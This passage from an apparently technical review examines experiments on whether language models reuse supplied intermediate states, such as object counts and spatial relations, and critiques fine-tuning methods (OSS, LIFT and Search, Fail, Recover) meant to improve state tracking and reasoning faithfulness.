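Each of 80 scenes supplied two sequences of changes, which makes 160. For sequence i, let Fᵢ be 1 if the model gets the starting count right and 0 if it does not. Tᵢ and Oᵢ record the unaided and aided results in the same way. The gap G is the share of unaided failures among the sequences with a correct starting count:

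G = Σ Fᵢ(1 − Tᵢ) / Σ Fᵢ.

The rescue rate R is the share of those failures that the model solves once the prompt states the count:

R = Σ Fᵢ(1 − Tᵢ)Oᵢ / Σ Fᵢ(1 − Tᵢ).

| Model | G | R |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.5% (64 of 104) | 54.7% (35 of 64) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50.0% (50 of 100) | 100% (50 of 50) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 11.5% (11 of 96) | 100% (11 of 11) |

The gap was smaller in larger models, although they were no better at counting. G excludes failures in which the model also gave the wrong starting count when asked directly. These made up 55 of the 66 failures by Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model, so its main difficulty was producing the state. They made up 54 of the 104 failures by the 9-billion-parameter model.

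R also ignores harm. In the 4-billion-parameter model, stating the count corrected 74 of 116 wrong answers but spoiled 15 of 44 right ones.

The models had to answer with thinking mode off and no written reasoning, so they could not write down the count before using it. The gap might be much smaller if they could. Xin found that large models, both base and post-trained, nearly always continue from an arrangement that is already written out.

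### What a rescued failure shows

If a model fails a problem without the added line but solves it with the line, that is better evidence of reuse than a correct answer to a problem it could already solve. The models always took their most probable next token, so a model would have failed again if given the same request, and the added line must have caused the success.

Stating the count might have helped by giving away the answer. In half of the sequences, the second change undoes the first, so the final count equals the stated one and a model could copy it. But copying cannot explain all 50 of the 9-billion-parameter model's rescued failures. They came from 37 scenes, each with one sequence that returns to the starting count and one that does not. At least 13 scenes therefore contributed both sequences, so at least 13 of the rescued answers required some arithmetic. With the count stated,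 this model was right on all 160 sequences.

The two larger models made no mistakes when Zhang and Lu removed the pictures and described the whole problem in words, so the arithmetic alone did not cause the failures either. The table shows the percent accuracy on the 160 sequences.

| Content of the prompt | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures and both changes | 27.5 | 35.0 | 58.8 |
| The same, with the starting count | 64.4 | 100 | 100 |
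| The same, with the count after the first change | 76.9 | 65.0 | 86.3 |
| The same, with that later count as an irrelevant entry | 26.3 | 30.0 | 59.4 |
| No pictures, starting count and both changes | 87.5 | 100 | 100 |

The third row comes closest to resuming a half-finished task. The prompt describes both changes but states that there are 3 cabinets after the first, so the model only has to add three more. Yet the two larger models did worse than when they received the starting count and had to apply both changes. Of the 4-billion-parameter model's 37 errors, 20 matched the result of applying the first change again, which in the cabinet example is 3 + 2 = 5. In those cases, it seems to have used the supplied count but applied the wrong change. All three models were right every time when the prompt contained only the current count and the remaining change, so that they didn't have to work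 out which change was left.

Zhang and Lu acknowledge that, even for the rescued failures, a correct count in one request does not show that the model had the count available in the request it failed. The added line also makes the pictures unnecessary, so the model may have treated the problem as plain arithmetic instead of connecting the number to the scene.

More importantly, the stated count always matched the picture. A wrong count would show whether a model used the number it was given. If the prompt gave the starting count as 4, a model that used it would answer 9, and one that counted the cabinets itself would answer 6. Zhang and Lu did supply altered counts, but only in requests without pictures, which asked for a single addition and labelled the number as hypothetical. The models made no mistakes on these requests, but nothing else in the prompt could have led them to a different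 answer.

### The same value with a different label

The irrelevant entry in Zhang and Lu's control was a line about an unrelated register, which the prompt described as neither a count of the scene nor an update to it.

For the counting problems, they warn against comparing this register with the stated starting count, because the register contained the later count and appeared at a different point in the prompt. The register does match the line that states the count after the first change, since both give the same number at the same point and differ only in how they describe it. The 9-billion-parameter model was right on 104 sequences when the number was described as the count and on 48 when it was described as irrelevant. The larger model was right on 138 and 95, respectively. So the description mattered, although the register also included an instruction to disregard the number.

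A second experiment used spatial relations in 47 scenes. The model was given a scene, for example a red box to the left of a blue one. The prompt then reversed the horizontal axis, so that left became right, and added a step that changed nothing. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 47.

| Model | Starting relation | Unaided result | With the relation stated | With the relation in an irrelevant register |
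|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 35 | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42 | 11 | 37 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41 | 4 | 47 | 14 |

This is a stronger test than counting because the right answer is always the opposite of the stated relation, so copying it fails. The two larger models gained far more from the stated relation than from the register, while the smallest gained nothing. The 9-billion-parameter model got all seven questions about depth wrong when the prompt stated the relation, though it had answered five of them correctly unaided.

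However, the largest model answered only four questions correctly unaided, while guessing between the two possible relations in each question would give about 23 correct answers. The model probably described the picture as it stood and overlooked the reversed axis. If so, it had the right state but misunderstood what to do with it, and the stated relation may have helped by making clear that the question was about something other than the picture.

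The wording of a question can produce this kind of failure even in simple arithmetic. Zhang and Lu gave the models 96 short programs, each with a starting value and two changes to it, and asked for the value at "S1", the state between the changes. The two larger models got none right and almost always gave the final value. When the question asked for the value after the first change but before the second, all three models got all 96 right. If a test refers to states only by such labels, a model that misreads the question could be scored as failing to track the state.

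### Swaps that never moved the count

Zhang and Lu also tried to move a count from one word problem to another through the activations of the untuned 9-billion-parameter model. In one pair, the recipient problem reaches 2 after its first change and then adds 3, which gives 5. The donor problem reaches 12 after its first change and ends at 11. If the donor's intermediate count replaced the recipient's, the answer should be 12 + 3 = 15.

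They made 384 such swaps, covering 16 pairs at eight layers and three positions. None produced the counterfactual answer, and only 13 changed the answer at all. The swaps reuse the same 16 pairs, so they are much weaker evidence than 384 separate problems would be.

Each swap also replaced the activation of only one token. That was enough in Zhou and colleagues' looped transformers, which kept a vector for each input symbol, but a large language model may spread a count over many tokens. The original numbers also remained in the text, as they did in Dalton's carry swaps.

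In a related experiment, Zhang and Lu copied activations from runs with the stated starting count into runs that had failed without it. They used one group of scenes to choose the two most promising places to copy, then tested each on 17 failures from other scenes. Copying at either place corrected none of the failures, although stating the starting count in writing had corrected all 17. The single activation they copied therefore did not carry everything the written count contributed.

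### Operational State Supervision

To address this gap, Zhang and Lu proposed Operational State Supervision (OSS), a form of supervised fine-tuning. Answer-only training shows the model a scene and a claim and teaches it to label the claim as supported, contradictory or unknown. OSS keeps these examples and adds two kinds of example whose target output is a state.

The first kind asks for a fact in a fixed format that lists the objects, the property and its value. A fact is written the same way whether it is the whole question or the starting point of a longer one. The second kind asks for the value after one or more changes. For the cabinet scene, the target for the picture and "add two" would be a count of 3, and the target for the picture and both changes would be a count of 6. The targets come from scene annotations and from programs that apply the changes, never from a model's own predictions.

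Zhang and Lu fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B in several ways and tested each version on 5,608 claims. Many claims come in pairs, one true and one false, about the same evidence. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model labels both claims correctly, so a model that labels every claim as supported scores zero. All results are percentages.

| Fine-tuning | Transformations: all claims | Transformations: pairs | Whole test: all claims | Whole test: pairs |
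|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 31.6 | 56.5 | 44.5 |
| Answers only, natural mix | 74.3 | 50.7 | 42.6 | 51.2 |
| Answers only, balanced mix | 62.3 | 38.7 | 53.4 | 74.0 |
| OSS, states after changes only | 73.2 | 56.2 | 55.1 | 78.3 |
| OSS, complete | 82.4 | 68.4 | 58.3 | 86.8 |

The balanced mix draws evenly on the benchmark's four types of reasoning. Zhang and Lu mainly compare OSS with the answer-only model trained on this mix, which makes the gain on transformations look largest, at 20 points for all claims and 30 points for pairs. But the natural mix produced a better answer-only model for transformations. OSS still clearly improves on that model, by 8 points for all claims and 18 points for pairs.

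The fine-tuned models also became much less likely to use the label "unknown". The test contains 3,542 paired claims and 2,066 claims whose correct label is "unknown". The OSS model's pair accuracy of 86.8% corresponds to about 3,074 correct labels, and its overall accuracy of 58.3% to about 3,267, so it labelled at most 193 of the unknown claims correctly, or about 9%. The untuned model got about half of these right on the full benchmark. Zhang and Lu report this loss for all the fine-tuned versions, and it explains why overall accuracy rose by less than two points while pair accuracy nearly doubled.

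The results do not show that OSS closed the gap it was designed for. Zhang and Lu report G and R only for the untuned models, and they evaluated the OSS model without supplying any state, correct or wrong. The model may have learned to recognise states more reliably, to apply changes more reliably, or both. The added training examples mostly train it to produce states from pictures, and none supplies a count for it to use. To find out whether OSS improved reuse, an experimenter would have to repeat the three requests with the fine-tuned model and add a version with a false starting count.

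### LIFT: training on what follows an altered step

In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on reasoning that continues after a program has replaced one step with an irrelevant fact.

The replacement comes from a collection of equations and encyclopaedic facts, sorted into groups by topic. The program picks the group closest to the original step and then, within that group, the fact least like it. The model rewrites the fact in the style of the original step and reasons on from there. The step's score is

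log p(original answer | original trace) − log p(original answer | altered trace).

If the alteration lowers the probability of the original answer from 90% to 30%, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. A score near zero means that the alteration barely changed the probability.

These scores determine which traces the model trains on:

1. Swaroop and colleagues discard traces that score below 0.5, in which the model has usually ignored the inserted fact or corrected itself.
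2. They discard traces that score above 8, where the original answer has become about 3,000 times less likely and the text is usually incoherent.
3. They convert the remaining scores into weights between 0.05 and 1, so that the traces with the greatest disruption count most.
4. They give no weight to the text up to and including the inserted fact. The model learns to continue after such a fact but not to write one.

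This selection mostly removes traces in which the model noticed the irrelevant fact and returned to the problem. For the two Qwen models, Swaroop and colleagues also generated the continuations with much more randomness than usual, partly to make the models less likely to return to the original answer.

The last step of the method works against the earlier ones. To protect accuracy, the researchers append the true answer to the traces that have high weights. In these traces, the altered step did the most to lead the reasoning away from the original answer, so the true answer may not follow from the lines above it. When it doesn't, the example teaches the model to follow the altered step in its reasoning but ignore it in its answer, which is not a faithful continuation.

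Measured faithfulness nevertheless rose in every comparison. The table gives the average score of the altered steps and the accuracy on undisturbed problems. SVAMP, like GSM8K, contains arithmetic word problems, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that combine several facts. The comparison models were fine-tuned on final answers alone but also wrote out their reasoning in the test.

| Model and benchmark | Score, answers only | Score, LIFT | Accuracy, answers only | Accuracy, LIFT |
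|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 1.16 | 1.71 | 50% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B, SVAMP | 1.04 | 2.01 | 70% | 69% |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 0.07 | 0.72 | 77% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.58 | 1.33 | 90% | 87% |
| Qwen3-8B, SVAMP | 0.54 | 0.98 | 97% | 95% |
| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA | 0.09 | 0.45 | 87% | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 0.59 | 1.12 | 90% | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B, SVAMP | 0.47 | 0.91 | 93% | 93% |
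| Qwen3-4B, StrategyQA | 0.03 | 0.58 | 87% | 86% |

For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, altering a step made the original answer about 1.8 times less likely after answer-only training and 3.8 times less likely after LIFT. The relative gains were largest on StrategyQA, mainly because scores there started near zero.

Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy. That holds for most rows, but Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell by nine points, and the published confidence intervals for its two scores do not overlap.

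The choice of comparison model may also make LIFT look better than it is. Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju had found in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) that ordinary fine-tuning lowered measured faithfulness. Training on answers alone does not directly teach a model to rely on its steps, so the comparison models may have been less faithful than the untuned models. Part of LIFT's advantage could then come from avoiding this loss, and the untuned models' scores would show whether it does.

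A higher score shows that an altered step disturbs the answer more, not that the model reasons correctly from it. An irrelevant fact has no definite consequence for the problem, so there is no counterfactual answer for the model to reach. Li and Goyal also inserted irrelevant reasoning, but they counted a return to the right answer as success, whereas LIFT counts it as unfaithful.

Swaroop and colleagues also tested whether the effect was limited to strange insertions by cutting a trace off before a given step. The original answer again lost more probability after LIFT than after answer-only training, with the average drop rising from 3.95 to 5.32 for Mistral-7B on GSM8K. The fine-tuned models evidently needed their written steps more. This is useful to someone who wants the steps to affect the answer, but it could also make the models easier to derail. Nadgir and colleagues found that equation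 solvers that wrote their state after every operation were more accurate on undisturbed problems but easier to derail.

A more precise version of LIFT would replace a step with a wrong but relevant value. If a problem's third step gives 8 apples, the program could change it to 6, calculate the answer that follows, and select the traces that reach that answer. This would select for correct continuation from the altered state rather than for any disruption.

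### Training on inserted notes

LIFT trains a model to continue after a bad step. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) trained models to leave a bad branch and resume from an earlier state. Their method suits puzzles in which a program can check each move.

At each turn, the model can add a step, give a final answer, or go back to a numbered earlier step and state a reason. It first learns from correct solutions, then explores from partly finished ones while the checking program labels its moves as valid or invalid. Failed branches also become training examples, with the target of returning to the point before the mistake.

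The model starts exploring near the end of a correct solution, where little remains to do, and its starting point gradually moves back towards the beginning. It thus practises continuing from partial solutions from a reference solver. In the Sudoku task, every step contains the whole grid, so the latest line is a full state.

When the model goes back, the software that runs it deletes the abandoned branch from the text. Without a record of what went wrong, the model may make the same mistake again, so the software can insert a short note with the checker's reason and a summary of the failed branch.

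Another program puts these notes into the model's context; the model never writes them and is not trained to predict them. It has to continue from them, which it would not learn from correct solutions alone. Beresnev and colleagues therefore insert synthetic notes after matching failures during fine-tuning and train the model on the step that should come next.

Their graph task shows why a note can matter. The model must find a path from a start to a goal, but it sees only the exits from its current position. Suppose the start leads to A and B, and the path through A fails two moves later. When the model returns to the start, it sees the same exits as before, so only a note that the path through A failed gives it a reason to choose B.

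The researchers compared their method with fine-tuning on correct solutions alone. The gains are in percentage points of problems solved.

| Task | Gain |
|---|---|
| Hidden graphs | 72.7 |
| 4-by-4 Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 17 |
| 4-by-4 Sudoku, hardest puzzles | 18 |
| The same Sudoku with written explanations, mixed difficulty | 27 |
| The same Sudoku with written explanations, hardest puzzles | 14 |
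| Blocksworld (rearranging stacks of blocks) | 13 |

The graph experiments used Qwen3-0.6B and only 300 training examples, so even a very small model can learn to recover when the task requires it. Part of the large gain was to be expected, because the comparison model was trained only on correct paths and saw no examples of turning back, which this task often requires.

These figures measure the whole method, including the failed branches and the extra exploration, so they do not isolate the effect of the notes. A higher solve rate also does not show that a model used a note's content. In the graph example, a model that returned to the start and picked an exit at random would choose B half the time. A false note that B had failed would distinguish this model from one that relied on the note, which would go to A even though A leads nowhere.
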